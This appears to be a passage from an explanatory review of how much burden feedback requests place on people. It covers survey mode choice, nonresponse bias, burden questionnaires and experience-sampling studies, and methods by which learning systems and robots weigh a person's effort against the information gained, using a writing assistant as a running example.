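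It is less clear that the unwanted mode caused the shortcuts. The researchers assigned modes at random, but they could not assign preferences, and each person decided whether to reply. Of the 423 people who answered in a non-preferred mode, 324 had wanted an interviewer, which none of the four arrangements offered. These people may differ from those who like mail or the web in ways that also affect how they fill in forms. When the researchers excluded them, most of the differences between layouts stayed the same size or grew, but many were no longer statistically significant. The results held after adjusting for age, education, income and other characteristics. The effects were in the same direction but weaker when the researchers compared people by the mode they first received, which is closer to the random assignment, instead of the mode they used.

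### How stable is a stated preference?

The Nebraska researchers asked about people's preferences by telephone, which probably influenced the answers. In 1979, Robert Groves and Robert Kahn reported that about 22% of people interviewed in person would have preferred another mode, compared with about 60% of people interviewed by telephone. If preferences didn't depend on how the researchers asked, the two groups should have favoured in-person interviews equally. Part of the difference may come from who agrees to each kind of interview, since people who hate the telephone tend to refuse telephone interviews.

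More recent evidence also suggests that people get used to the mode in which researchers first contact them. *Associations between survey completion mode and sociodemographic factors* (2025), a study of people eligible for lung cancer screening, found a much stronger preference for mail at its Oklahoma site than at its Massachusetts site. The paper attributes this less to regional taste than to the Oklahoma researchers having first contacted everyone by mail.

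People's choice of format is also easy to shift. *So, you want to do a mixed-mode survey?* (Olson, 2023) describes experiments in two parts of Nebraska in which some households got a paper questionnaire with a web link on its cover. The link raised the share of respondents who answered online by a few percentage points but barely changed the overall response rate. For these additional web respondents, the choice between paper and web apparently depended on little more than which one was in front of them.

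Stated preferences still contain some information. In Nebraska, they predicted who would respond a year later. In *Assessing the Effects of Participant Preference and Demographics*, a study of women attending breast screening in Canada, 80% of the 1,192 who completed the questionnaire used the mode they had named beforehand. But if a writing assistant uses a pop-up to ask how people would like to give feedback, the answers will probably overstate their preference for pop-ups.

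### Offering a choice

Instead of asking people which format they prefer, a survey could include both a paper form and a web link and let them use either. This used to lower response rates. *When More Gets You Less* (Fulton and Medway, 2012) combined 19 experiments that compared mail-only surveys with surveys offering mail and web at the same time. Offering the choice reduced the odds of a response by about 13% (odds ratio 0.87). For a mail survey with a response rate of 51%, the average in these experiments, that would mean a drop to about 47.5%. Response was lower with the choice in 17 of the 19 comparisons.

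Fulton and Medway suggest three explanations. Choosing between two modes takes extra effort and may make both look less attractive. People can fill in a paper form as soon as they open the post, but to answer online they have to go to a computer, and they may never do it. Others may start online and give up because of technical problems. None of these explanations depends on people disliking either mode, and those who were happy with paper could still use it. The result is therefore a reason not to make people choose, but it does not show that giving them their preferred mode is a mistake.

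The penalty seems to have shrunk since then. Edwards and Perkins (2024) pooled eight trials and found no clear difference between offering a choice and offering mail only (odds ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). But compared with an electronic questionnaire alone, a choice raised the odds of a response by 63% across ten trials. In *A Comparison of Single- and Mixed-Response Mode Treatments in a Mail Survey* (Heimel, Medway and Horwitz, 2024), the paper-only group responded less than most of the others. The people sampled had already answered another national survey, so they may not be typical.

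In a newer Nebraska experiment, *Has Anything Changed in a Decade?*, Olson and Smyth (2022) randomly assigned 10,000 households to four arrangements in 2020, which allows a direct comparison.

| Arrangement | Response rate | Share of respondents answering online |
|---|---|---|
| Mail only | 32.7% | – |
| Web only | 22.1% | 97% |
| Web first, paper later | 31.6% | 59% |
| Both at once | 33.4% | 26% |

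Offering both web and mail at once did not lower the response rate here, while offering only the web still drew about a third fewer respondents than mail. Starting with the web more than doubled the share of people who answered online but lowered the response rate by about two percentage points.

Survey organisations push people towards the web mainly to save money. Across 37 surveys at two American universities, Olson reports that a completed response cost about $47 in mail-only surveys and $29 in mixed-mode surveys. Some organisations therefore let people answer by mail or web but pay them extra to use the web, a design known as Choice+.

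In *Balancing Cost and Response in Longitudinal Surveys*, Dursa, Fales and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Choice+ on 15,135 American veterans of the Gulf War era who had taken part in one or two of the study's three earlier rounds. Half received a paper form and a web link together, with $20 for answering on paper and $40 for answering online. The other half first received only the web link, with $20 for using it, and got the paper form and the $20 web bonus in week five. Response rates were 47.5% with both modes at once and 44.7% with the web first, and the first design cost 16% more per completed survey. Dursa and colleagues favour the second as better value. The small difference in response could come from the timing of either the paper form or the bonus, because the groups differed in both. Both designs included the bonus, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped.

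The payments show how strongly some veterans preferred paper. In the group offered both modes from the start, 31% of respondents answered on paper for $20 when they could have had $40 for answering online. Some may not have had internet access, but the others gave up $20 to use the mode they wanted. Unlike the households swayed by a link on a cover, these veterans would have needed more than an extra $20 to switch.

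### Who drops out

A low response rate does damage when the people who stay away would have answered differently from those who reply. The resulting error is called nonresponse bias, and for an average it equals

bias = share who do not answer × (average among those who answer − average among those who do not)

Suppose the writing assistant has 100 users, half of whom prefer short drafts and half long ones. Reading two long drafts is tedious, so 30 of the users who prefer them stop answering comparisons. Of the 70 who remain, 50 prefer short drafts, so the system estimates that 71% of all its users do. The formula gives the same error, 0.3 × (71% − 0%) = 21 percentage points. Asking the remaining 70 more questions would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

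Web-only surveys have a similar problem with people who are less comfortable online. In the breast screening study, older women were more likely to prefer mail and the telephone, while more educated women tended to prefer the web. *Associations between survey completion mode and sociodemographic factors* also finds that older people and those who did not identify as White were more likely to prefer mail, and lung cancer screening research already includes too few non-White participants.

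To see how much this distorts a survey, Olson and Smyth compared their respondents with official population figures using Cohen's *w*, which is zero for a perfect match and around 0.1 for a small mismatch. On computer and phone ownership and internet access, the web-only group averaged 0.184, compared with 0.110 to 0.116 for the three groups that could use paper. On age, education, income and other background characteristics, the four groups were about equally unrepresentative, at 0.20 to 0.23. People may not respond for reasons that have little to do with the mode. In a mail-only example from Olson, adults under 45 made up 27% of respondents but 46% of the population.

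A survey may also lose a few responses without harm. The veterans who started with the web were slightly less likely to respond, but the two groups of respondents had similar education and incomes and gave similar answers to nearly all the health questions. Both groups could eventually use paper, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if a survey never offered it.

Persuading everyone to stay does not remove the bias if those who dislike the format stop trying. *Presidential Address. Far From Ordinary Questions* (2020) makes the general point that answers become less comparable when a question is harder for some groups than for others. Suppose the 30 users who dislike comparisons keep answering but click at random. Their answers split evenly, adding 15 votes for short drafts and 15 for long ones, and the system estimates that 65% of its users like short drafts.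 This estimate is closer to the true 50% than before, but the response rate is now 100%, so the developer has less reason to suspect a problem.

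## What does being asked cost the person?

Besides taking time, a request for feedback can interrupt people's work, irritate them or reach them when they cannot deal with it. The same question also takes some people far longer to answer than others. Researchers disagree about whether frequent questions or long ones bother people more. In two experiments, people who got more frequent questions complained more but kept answering at about the same rate, so a high response rate is weak evidence that the burden is low.

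### Measuring burden

Researchers in human-computer interaction measure burden partly by asking people about it. *User Burden Scale* (Suh, Shahriaree and colleagues, 2016) presents a 20-item questionnaire on six kinds of burden. People rate each item from 0 to 4, so the total runs from 0 to 80.

*Supporting Long-Term Health Monitoring by Reducing User Burden and Enhancing User Benefit* (Suh, 2019) describes how the team built the scale. They started with eight kinds of burden, interviewed 12 people about 24 systems, and wrote 15 items for each kind. Pilot studies with more than 900 online workers helped them cut the list to 26 items. They then used answers from 274 people to find groups of items that tended to get similar scores, and found six groups instead of eight. Mental burden had merged with emotional burden, and time with social burden.

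To validate the final version, the team had 375 people rate one system they still used and one they had abandoned.

| Kind of burden | Example of an item | Highest possible score | Average, still in use | Average, abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of use | The system is hard to learn | 16 | 1.22 | 3.83 |
| Physical | It causes pain | 12 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Time and social | I use it more than I should | 16 | 4.57 | 3.14 |
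| Mental and emotional | I feel guilty when I use it | 16 | 1.39 | 2.37 |
| Privacy | I worry about what it shares | 12 | 2.59 | 3.66 |
| Financial | It is too expensive | 8 | 0.93 | 1.38 |
| Total | | 80 | 11.21 | 15.38 |

Abandoned systems scored higher on everything except time and social burden. Suh suggests that a system nobody uses no longer takes up time. Another likely reason is that these items are mostly about overuse, and people overuse things they like. (Participants rated Facebook most often.) The user of the writing assistant complains instead that it keeps bothering her, and none of the 20 items is about interruptions. The scale also cannot separate her irritation with the comparisons from irritation with the drafts, because it does not distinguish a system's design from its content. Suh also did not test whether people give the same scores twice, or whether a high score predicts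 that someone will quit. Abandoned systems may have scored higher just because people remember them less kindly after giving them up.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is an older questionnaire about the workload of a task. People rate its mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. It is better suited to comparing feedback formats because a researcher can give it once after ten comparisons and again after ten typed remarks. But it does not cover privacy or money. In Suh's data, the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.51, so they overlap but are far from interchangeable.

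A system can also record signs of burden in people's behaviour without asking them anything. Quitting seems to be a fairly good sign. Ponnada, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the User Burden Scale, adding two items on interruptions, and gave it to 177 people halfway through a year of surveys in *Longitudinal User Engagement with Microinteraction Ecological Momentary Assessment (μEMA)*. Those who later withdrew had rated the burden of the phone surveys at 52 on a scale from 19 to 95, compared with 44 for those who finished.

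Skipped questionnaires are harder to interpret. In *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden, compliance*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues sent students in Belgium several questionnaires a day for two weeks. The students missed 2,366 of them and gave reasons for only 273. In 70% of these cases they had been unable to respond, in 14% the prompt had disturbed them, and in 5% they had not felt like it. So most of the explained skips were not protests, although students who were fed up may not have bothered to explain.

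### Choosing when to interrupt

Both of these studies used experience sampling, in which a phone, watch or computer interrupts people during the day to ask what they are doing or feeling. Kapoor and Horvitz (2008), in *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, tested whether a system could learn as much from fewer interruptions. For two weeks, Microsoft employees ran a program called BusyBody on their work computers. A pop-up asked whether they were busy, meaning too busy to stop even for an urgent message. The program used their answers to learn to predict when they would be busy from signals such as typing, open windows and calendar entries.

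The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four rules for when the pop-up appeared, and analysed the data of 37 people:

- **Random:** at random times, four times an hour unless the person changed the rate.
- **Uncertainty:** whenever the program put the chance that the person was busy between 25% and 75%.
- **Cost-benefit:** whenever the expected improvement in the predictions outweighed the cost of interrupting, which the researchers set twice as high for a busy person.
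- **Cost-benefit with memory:** the same, except that the program could also set aside old answers that no longer fitted and bring them back later.

| Rule | Questions per day | Answered "busy" | Accuracy after two weeks | Annoyance (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.35 | 73% | 65.8% | 7.4 |
| Uncertainty | 19.73 | 64% | 62.8% | 6.4 |
| Cost-benefit | 16.17 | 63% | 71.0% | 6.2 |
| Cost-benefit with memory | 4.65 | 47% | 69.8% | 4.9 |

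Asking when the program was least sure, the simplest form of active learning, hardly reduced the number of questions. The rule with memory asked 78% fewer questions than random timing did, nearly all of them in the first week. Its predictions seemed about as accurate as the others, though the groups had only nine or ten people each. But none of the predictions were very good. People in the random group said they were busy 73% of the time, so always guessing "busy" would probably have beaten BusyBody's 65.8% accuracy for them.

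Annoyance fell by much less than the number of questions. This may be partly because everyone also got two random questions an hour, which the researchers needed to test the predictions, and people could not tell these from the rest. Annoyance also depended on things outside the program. One participant noticed that the pop-ups were more annoying when life in general was stressful.

Afterwards, 24 of the 36 people who completed a survey said they would rather the questions stopped after a training period of a few days. But 22 thought the effort would be worth it for a system that went on to protect them from interruptions. Many people apparently accept being asked questions if the questions eventually stop and they get something in return.

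### Frequent questions or long ones

A designer who wants more information can ask more often or ask more questions each time. Eisele and colleagues varied both, giving 163 students questionnaires of up to 30 or 60 questions three, six or nine times a day. Students rated the longer version 0.62 points more burdensome on a seven-point scale and completed it less often. Sending the questionnaire more often made no clear difference. Nine short questionnaires a day contain up to 270 questions and three long ones only 180, so the burden did not simply rise with the total number of questions.

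Two other student experiments found the reverse. *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance* (Hasselhorn and colleagues, 2021) reports that nine prompts a day were more burdensome than three, by 0.83 standard deviations. In their second experiment, 82 questions were no more burdensome than 33, according to Hasselhorn's dissertation, *The effects of design choices in ambulatory assessment studies on participant burden*. *Investigating Best Practices for Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Businelle, Hébert and colleagues, 2024) tested smaller differences with 411 American adults over four weeks.

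| Experiment | What changed | Burden | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele and colleagues | 60 questions instead of 30 | Higher | 84% instead of 89% (estimate for women with three prompts a day) |
| Eisele and colleagues | 9 prompts a day instead of 3 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Hasselhorn and colleagues | 9 prompts a day instead of 3 | Higher | 68% instead of 71%, not significant |
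| Hasselhorn's dissertation | 82 questions instead of 33 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Businelle and colleagues | 4 prompts a day instead of 2 | More people said "too many" | 84.5% instead of 82.4%, not significant |
| Businelle and colleagues | 25 questions instead of 15 | No clear change | 82.4% instead of 84.5%, not significant |

Payment may explain some of the disagreement. Eisele's students received 40, 60 or 80 euros depending on the number of prompts, but nothing extra for the longer questionnaire. When asked what a fair payment would be, students with nine prompts a day named 71 euros on average and those with three named 49, while the length of the questionnaire made no significant difference. These answers suggest that frequency was the burden, whereas the students' ratings pointed to length, so two ways of asking gave different results, as with the bets. However, the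 students knew what they would receive and may have started from that figure.

Payment can also make burden harder to detect from completion rates. Some of Businelle's participants got a dollar per questionnaire, while others got a sum that depended on the percentage they completed. The second group found the app more annoying but completed just as many questionnaires. Completion also didn't differ between slider questions and questions with fixed options, so one couldn't tell from completion rates alone whether people dislike sliders.

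People may also respond differently to frequent questionnaires than to long ones. Ulitzsch, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effect of experience sampling study design*, reanalysed the answers of Eisele's students, using the time they spent on each screen to detect carelessness. According to a University of Oslo abstract of the study, more frequent questionnaires led to more careless answers, but longer ones did not. The students may have coped with long questionnaires by skipping them and with frequent ones by paying less attention.

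Very short questions can be tolerable even when they come constantly. On most days, Ponnada's participants got a one-tap question on a smartwatch four times an hour, such as whether they felt stressed. On the other days, their phones prompted them once an hour to answer 18 to 23 questions. Over a full year, the watch would interrupt them about 16,700 times and the phone 1,440 times. Yet after six months, those who went on to finish the study rated the burden of the watch questions at 39 and that of the phone surveys at 44. Participants as a whole answered 80% of the watch prompts that reached them and 71% of the phone prompts, even though they received monthly pay only for answering the phone surveys.

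The result is less surprising when one counts questions instead of interruptions, because the phone surveys contained at least 26,000 questions. The phone questions also had more answer options, and a watch is easier to reach than a phone. For the writing assistant, the study supports asking for a quick tap now and then over sending a long monthly questionnaire. It gives less support to asking for comparisons, because they require extra reading.

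Reviews that compare many studies cannot establish how the number of prompts per day affects completion rates. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Daily Activities in Individuals With Neurological Disorders* finds completion rates from about 55% to over 90%, with no clear link to the number of prompts per day. But studies that prompt people more often tend to run for fewer days, as *Readdressing the Ongoing Challenge of Missing Data in Youth Ecological Momentary Assessment* shows for studies of children and teenagers. The shorter duration may therefore hide the effect of more frequent prompts.

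### Who finds it harder

The same format can take one person much more time or effort than another. Suppose the writing assistant's second draft has 200 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 50 seconds to read it, while someone who reads 80 words a minute, perhaps in a second language, needs two and a half minutes. A thumbs-up takes either of them about a second. Typed remarks are harder for people who write slowly or have limited use of their hands. A blind user who compares two drafts has to listen to both and remember the first.

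The timing of prompts also suits some people better than others. In *Capturing Movement Behaviors in Latinas*, a study of 66 women, 32% agreed that the prompts came at convenient times and 23% disagreed. One woman said she had sometimes been busy with her children. Being asked can also cost money. Suh tested a system that asked parents about their child's development by text message, and paid an extra $20 to those whose phone plans charged for texts.

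Being asked can burden people emotionally even when answering takes little time or skill. In *Piloting an ecological momentary assessment block design to examine suicide outcomes*, several participants found the surveys easy to complete but emotionally difficult to answer, and some felt guilty about the ones they missed. A question about mood that takes ten seconds on a good day may be painful to answer during a depressive episode.

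Businelle and colleagues found that people with a history of substance use problems completed 78.4% of their questionnaires, compared with 84.3% for everyone else. People with probable depression completed 82.2%, compared with 84.3% for those without it. Income, education and health literacy made no clear difference, but this is not very reassuring because the study admitted only people who owned a suitable smartphone and read English above a sixth-grade level. Ponnada's study likewise excluded people who did not speak and read English or whose physical or cognitive limitations prevented them from taking part. Completion rates also don't measure how long people take, so someone who needs three times as long as others to finish a questionnaire still counts as having completed it.

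A choice of formats can help. *Feasibility and Utility of Multimodal Micro Ecological Momentary Assessment on a Smartwatch* (Le, Potter and colleagues, 2025) asked 20 people every five minutes for a week what they were doing, and let them answer by speaking or tapping. They answered 72.4% of the prompts. Their choice depended on the person and the situation, since speaking leaves the hands free but can be awkward in public, so a person's preference may change several times a day.

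### Adding up the seconds

The United States has treated answering government questions as a burden since 1980, when Congress passed the Paperwork Reduction Act. A federal agency that wants to ask ten or more people the same questions must normally estimate the burden, invite public comments and get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The basic estimate multiplies the number of respondents by the number of responses each gives per year and the average time per response, including the time to read the instructions and find the information. If 200,000 people fill in a half-hour form twice a year, the burden is 200,000 hours a year.

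OMB adds up these estimates in a yearly report. OMB (2023) put the total at 11.4 billion hours for fiscal year 2018. For 2023 it was 10.5 billion, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *From cuts to costs*. That is about 31 hours per US resident, although organisations fill in many of the forms. CPA Practice Advisor's *Americans to Spend 11.6 Billion Hours Completing Federal Compliance Forms* (2026) gives a newer figure of 11.6 billion hours and counts more than 10,000 forms on OMB's current list. This figure may not be directly comparable with those in the yearly reports.

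Counting the hours people spend on forms leaves out how they experience them, so *Short and sweet* offers one-item and three-item survey measures of how onerous people find their dealings with government. The Niskanen Center's *How to fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* argues that public comments in the review process rarely help but cause enormous delays, so agencies put off or abandon useful surveys. When the Department of Transportation invited comments on one of its information collections in August 2025, it received none in 60 days. Still, the Niskanen Center acknowledges that official reviews can remove a great deal of unnecessary burden.

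The Act does not apply to questions that companies ask their users, but the same calculation is easy to do for these questions. If a question takes 10 seconds and 100 million users answer it once a week, they spend about 278,000 hours a week on it, as much time as about 7,000 full-time employees work.

One could object that each user loses less than nine minutes a year, and that adding up losses nobody notices produces a large number without any real harm. The objection is partly right. Benefits add up in the same way, so if the answers save every user 11 seconds a week, the question is worth the time. But the total is useful for deciding how many people to ask. If the system needs only 100,000 answers a week, the operator can ask a random 100,000 users, at a cost of 278 hours, and leave the other 99.9 million alone. (This does not work when the system has to learn each user's own taste.)

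Users also answer questions from many operators. Someone who spends ten seconds a week on a question from each of 50 apps and websites spends over seven hours a year answering them, even though each operator can truthfully call its own question trivial. The ten seconds also exclude the time it takes to get back to work after an interruption. If one user in twenty takes a minute instead, the weekly total rises by a quarter, to about 347,000 hours, and the people who find the question hardest to answer spend all of the extra time.

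## How can a learning system weigh a person's effort against what it learns?

A learning system can estimate how much each question would teach it, subtract a penalty for the person's effort, and stop asking when no question would teach enough to outweigh the penalty. Researchers have built robots along these lines, some of which choose the format as well as the question. The calculation is easy once someone has decided how many seconds of a person's time one bit of information is worth, a decision that designers have mostly made themselves so far.

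### Questions people can answer

Some questions waste effort because the person cannot answer them. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast someone would like it to reach for a plate. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely, a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second splits the possibilities in half. But the two motions look the same to the person, so the robot learns nothing from the answer.

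The researchers avoid such questions by choosing the one with the highest information gain:

gain = H(preference) − H(preference | answer)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. For two possibilities with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, it is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*), which equals one bit when they are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the answer is known, averaged over the possible answers.

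The total uncertainty about the preference and the answer together is the same whichever of them one learns first:

H(answer) + H(preference | answer) = H(preference) + H(answer | preference)

Rearranging this gives a more useful form of the rule:

gain = H(answer) − H(answer | preference)

The first term measures the system's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second measures how much uncertainty would remain if the system already had her preference, since she might hesitate or slip. A good question therefore has an answer that the system cannot predict but the person can give with confidence.

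Suppose the writing assistant assigns equal probability to its user preferring short drafts and preferring long ones, and shows her one of each. If she prefers short drafts, she picks the short one with probability 0.9, and if she prefers long drafts, with probability 0.1. Each answer therefore has a 50% chance, so the assistant's uncertainty about the answer is one bit. Given her preference, 0.47 bits would remain, so the gain is 0.53 bits. Now suppose the two drafts differ only in a comma that she doesn't care about. Each answer still has a 50% chance, but this would also be true given her preference, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

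An older rule, volume removal, doesn't account for this difference. It gives every possible preference a weight, multiplies the weight by the probability of the person's answer under that preference, and picks the question expected to remove the most total weight. In the example, both preferences start with a weight of 0.5. After the user picks the short draft, the weights are 0.45 and 0.05, so the odds have moved to nine to one. After the coin toss, they are 0.25 and 0.25, so the odds are still even. Both questions remove half the total weight, so volume removal rates them equally and may well pick the useless one.

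Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score under volume removal. That rule had worked in practice only because computer searches rarely found the highest-scoring question, and the questions they found instead happened to be more useful.

Fifteen people tested the volume-removal and information-gain rules in simulated driving and tossing tasks, and 12 people tested them with a real robot arm. In each task, people answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, information gain also gave them fewer pairs that they could not tell apart, and they preferred what the robot had learned from it. So switching from volume removal to information gain helps both the learner and the person.

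Here, though, "easy" means only that the person can tell which option she prefers. The rule doesn't account for how long she needs to find out, so an easy choice between two 2,000-word reports may still take a quarter of an hour.

### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for the person's effort from each question's information gain. The robot asks the question with the highest net value and stops when every question's net value is negative. The penalty can reflect how long an answer takes or how many similar questions the person has already seen.

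In the example with short and long drafts, suppose each comparison costs the equivalent of 0.1 bits. The first is worth asking because it should bring 0.53 bits. After one answer, the assistant is 90% sure of the user's taste, and a second comparison should bring 0.21 bits, which is still more than it costs. If the second answer agrees with the first, a third would bring only 0.03 bits, so the assistant stops. If the two answers contradict each other, they cancel out, and another comparison is worth 0.53 bits again. (This assumes that her slips are independent. If she misunderstood the question, she may give the same wrong answer every time.)

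Bıyık and colleagues prove that stopping at this point is the best policy. Several answers together cannot teach the robot more than the sum of what each would teach if the robot asked for it now. So if even the best question takes more effort than its answer is worth, a longer series of questions cannot make up the loss. The proof assumes that questions don't take less effort to answer as the person gets used to them.

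The researchers tested the stopping rule only with simulated users, and they did not base the penalty for asking questions on anyone's effort. They set the penalty's basic level so that the questions would end around when the robot's estimate stopped improving. That prevents pointless questions, but a person might have wanted to stop much earlier.

### Choosing the format too

A robot that can choose between formats needs a way to compare them, such as a demonstration with a yes-or-no answer. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) treats every answer as accepting some behaviours and rejecting others. Someone who compares two motions accepts one and rejects the other, while someone who demonstrates a motion accepts it over every other motion they could have shown. The same formula then gives the expected information, in bits, from any question in any format, and the INQUIRE algorithm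 picks the question with the highest value.

In most of the simulated tasks, INQUIRE asked for one demonstration first and then almost only for comparisons. Consistent with this, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) proves that a robot learns most efficiently when it collects demonstrations before comparisons. A demonstration covers whatever the person happens to show, while the robot can choose comparisons that address what is still unclear. In another task, where demonstrations were not allowed, INQUIRE asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 rounds and then switched to comparisons. The most informative format depends on what the learner already knows, so a designer who commits to one format will sometimes be using the wrong one.

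INQUIRE can also account for a person's effort. Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned effort values of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a yes-or-no answer. The algorithm then asked more yes-or-no questions, but it divides the expected information by the logarithm of the effort value, which greatly weakens the effect. A demonstration has four times the effort value of a yes-or-no answer, yet the algorithm prefers it once it is expected to provide more than about 1.9 times as much information. The researchers offer these values as an example and did not measure them.

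They also used a simulated teacher who always gave the best available answer, and assumed the same reliability in every format. Real people may be good at picking the better of two motions but bad at steering a robot arm. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal et al., 2022) shows that the best format depends on how reliable people are. It also shows that a learner does much worse if it overestimates their reliability, and better if it uses data to estimate their reliability in each format.

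Overestimating reliability also makes questions look more worthwhile than they are. Suppose the assistant assumes that its user answers in line with her taste 99% of the time, when the true figure is 75%. It would expect 0.92 bits of information from a comparison that provides only 0.19, nearly five times too much. It would therefore ask her to spend time on questions that are not worth the effort. After a single answer, it would also be 99% sure of a conclusion that is only 75% likely to be right.

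### Adding the chance of an answer

Even an informative format teaches nothing if the person ignores the request. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore give each format a cost and a probability that the person will answer. Their robot learns to avoid side effects such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. In each round, it selects situations in which its predictions have been poor, then asks about them in the format with the highest score:

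score = ψ / (V × C) + √(log *t* / (*n* + ε))

The version published in 2026 keeps this formula. The small constant ε prevents division by zero when *n* is zero, and the other terms work as follows:

| Term | Meaning | Effect on the format's score |
|---|---|---|
| ψ | Probability that the person answers in this format | Raises it |
| C | Time or mental effort that an answer takes | Lowers it |
| V | Gap between the person's feedback and the robot's predictions after training on it | Lowers it |
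| *t* | Number of the current round | Raises it slowly |
| *n* | How often the robot has received feedback in this format | Lowers it |

Halving the chance of an answer or doubling the effort halves the first part of the score.

V is more puzzling because the paper calls it the format's information gain, but dividing by information gain would favour the formats that teach least. As defined, V measures what the robot still gets wrong after training, so dividing by it favours formats whose feedback the robot has learned to reproduce. That makes some sense, but V can also be small because there was nothing to learn. If a person approves ten moves that the robot already rated as safe, V is close to zero and approval gets a very high score. The published algorithm also starts V at zero for every format, so calculating the first scores means dividing by zero unless the software adds a correction.

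The second part of the score is a bonus that encourages the robot to try formats it has rarely used. But *n* counts the feedback received, not the requests made, so a format that the person always ignores keeps its large bonus. If ε is 0.01, a format she has never answered gets a bonus of about 21 in round 100, while one she has answered ten times gets 0.7. Taken literally, the formula would make the robot keep asking in a format she ignores. A fixed budget limits how long this can continue, because every request uses part of it, whether or not she answers.

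The 2026 version adds an experiment in which 30 people taught a robot arm to deliver a toy and a box without hitting the objects on a table. They first practised four formats and rated how much effort each took and how likely they would be to answer in it. The values for effort and probability therefore came from the people who would be answering, which is rare in this research. Participants then taught the robot under four methods and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

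| Method | Penalty for collisions | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive formats, selected situations | 3.83 | 2.34 |
| Adaptive formats, random situations | 11.55 | 2.26 |
| Demonstrations only, selected situations | 10.50 | 2.56 |
| Most informative format for the person's estimated reliability | 5.00 | 2.64 |

The adaptive method clearly beat demonstrations alone. Its lead over the method based only on information is much less certain, since the difference in penalties is about as large as the standard error. Its workload was not significantly lower than any other method's. Participants rated how well the formats matched their preferences, and the adaptive method averaged 3.79 out of 7, slightly below the middle of the scale. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that a measure of effort and a probability are enough to capture what people want.

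One reason may be that the method treats the probability of an answer as fixed. A person who is happy to guide the arm at the start may be tired of it after twenty minutes, and people's preferred format can change several times a day. The method also treats every answer as accurate, so it cannot detect when someone who dislikes a format has started clicking at random.

### Making the same format easier

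A designer can also reduce the effort a format takes instead of choosing another one. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses the problem that people demonstrating a task cannot attend to everything at once. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug upright but forget to stay away from other people. Another demonstration would require her to repeat what she just found difficult. The paper's robot instead works out which aspects she neglected and asks her to compare two motions that differ in those aspects. It can also tell her what it is unsure about and ask her to focus on that.

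In an experiment with 12 people, targeting the questions and explaining them each helped the robot learn more from the same ten comparisons per task, and doing both helped most. But only the explanations made the questions easier and reduced people's workload. For the writing assistant, this suggests adding a line such as "I'm not sure how formal you want emails to clients" above the two drafts. The user spends a few seconds reading it but then knows what to look for.

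The explanations also had a drawback. One participant did not know how much priority to give the named aspect over the others, and another liked balancing all the aspects herself. In simulations, the robot's learning levelled off when people attended only to the aspect it asked about, because their answers no longer showed how they would trade that aspect off against the rest. When participants ranked the four versions of the system, they did not significantly prefer those with explanations.

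Merker and colleagues also evaluated these comparisons against corrective demonstrations that 12 other people had given in an earlier study. Both groups had filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire.

| Workload | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | Yes |
| Overall | 17.4 | 24.2 | No |
| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | No |

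Comparisons saved people the work of moving a heavy robot arm, but there is no good evidence that they saved mental effort. Correcting an email doesn't take that kind of physical work, so a writing assistant may gain little by replacing corrections with comparisons.

### Putting a price on seconds

The basic trade-off fits into one formula:

value = *p* × (bits − λ × seconds)

Here *p* is the chance that the person answers, and λ (lambda) is how many bits a second of her time is worth. The system may take up to 100 seconds of her time to learn one bit when λ = 0.01, but only 33 seconds when λ = 0.03.

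Suppose a writing assistant can ask a user to give one draft a thumbs up or down, or to compare two drafts. The comparison gets more answers because she has to pick a draft before she can send one.

| | Thumbs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an answer | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Bits per answer | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| Seconds per answer | 3 | 15 |
| Value at λ = 0.01 | 0.162 | 0.304 |
| Value at λ = 0.03 | 0.126 | 0.064 |

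When λ, the weight given to her time, is low, the comparison is worth much more than thumbs. If λ triples, thumbs are worth twice as much as the comparison. The two formats are equally good at a λ of about 0.024, or 42 seconds per bit. Above 0.035, the comparison has negative net value, and above 0.1 thumbs do too, so the assistant should not ask for either.

The choice of format thus depends on λ, which the mathematics does not determine. If the operator uses the answers to improve the product for a million people, each bit may be worth far more to the operator than to the user who provides it. Only the user spends time answering, so the operator has a reason to set λ too low. The user could set λ herself, but hardly anyone knows what a bit is worth to them. It would be easier to ask her how many minutes a week she is willing to spend on feedback and find the λ that keeps the assistant within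 that limit.

Using the same numbers for everyone also treats people unequally. For someone who needs 45 seconds to read the second draft instead of 15, the comparison has a value of only 0.064 at λ = 0.01, so the assistant should ask her for thumbs. If it uses the average reading time for everyone, it will give slow readers the format that suits fast ones. The formula also leaves out interruptions and other burdens that seconds do not measure.

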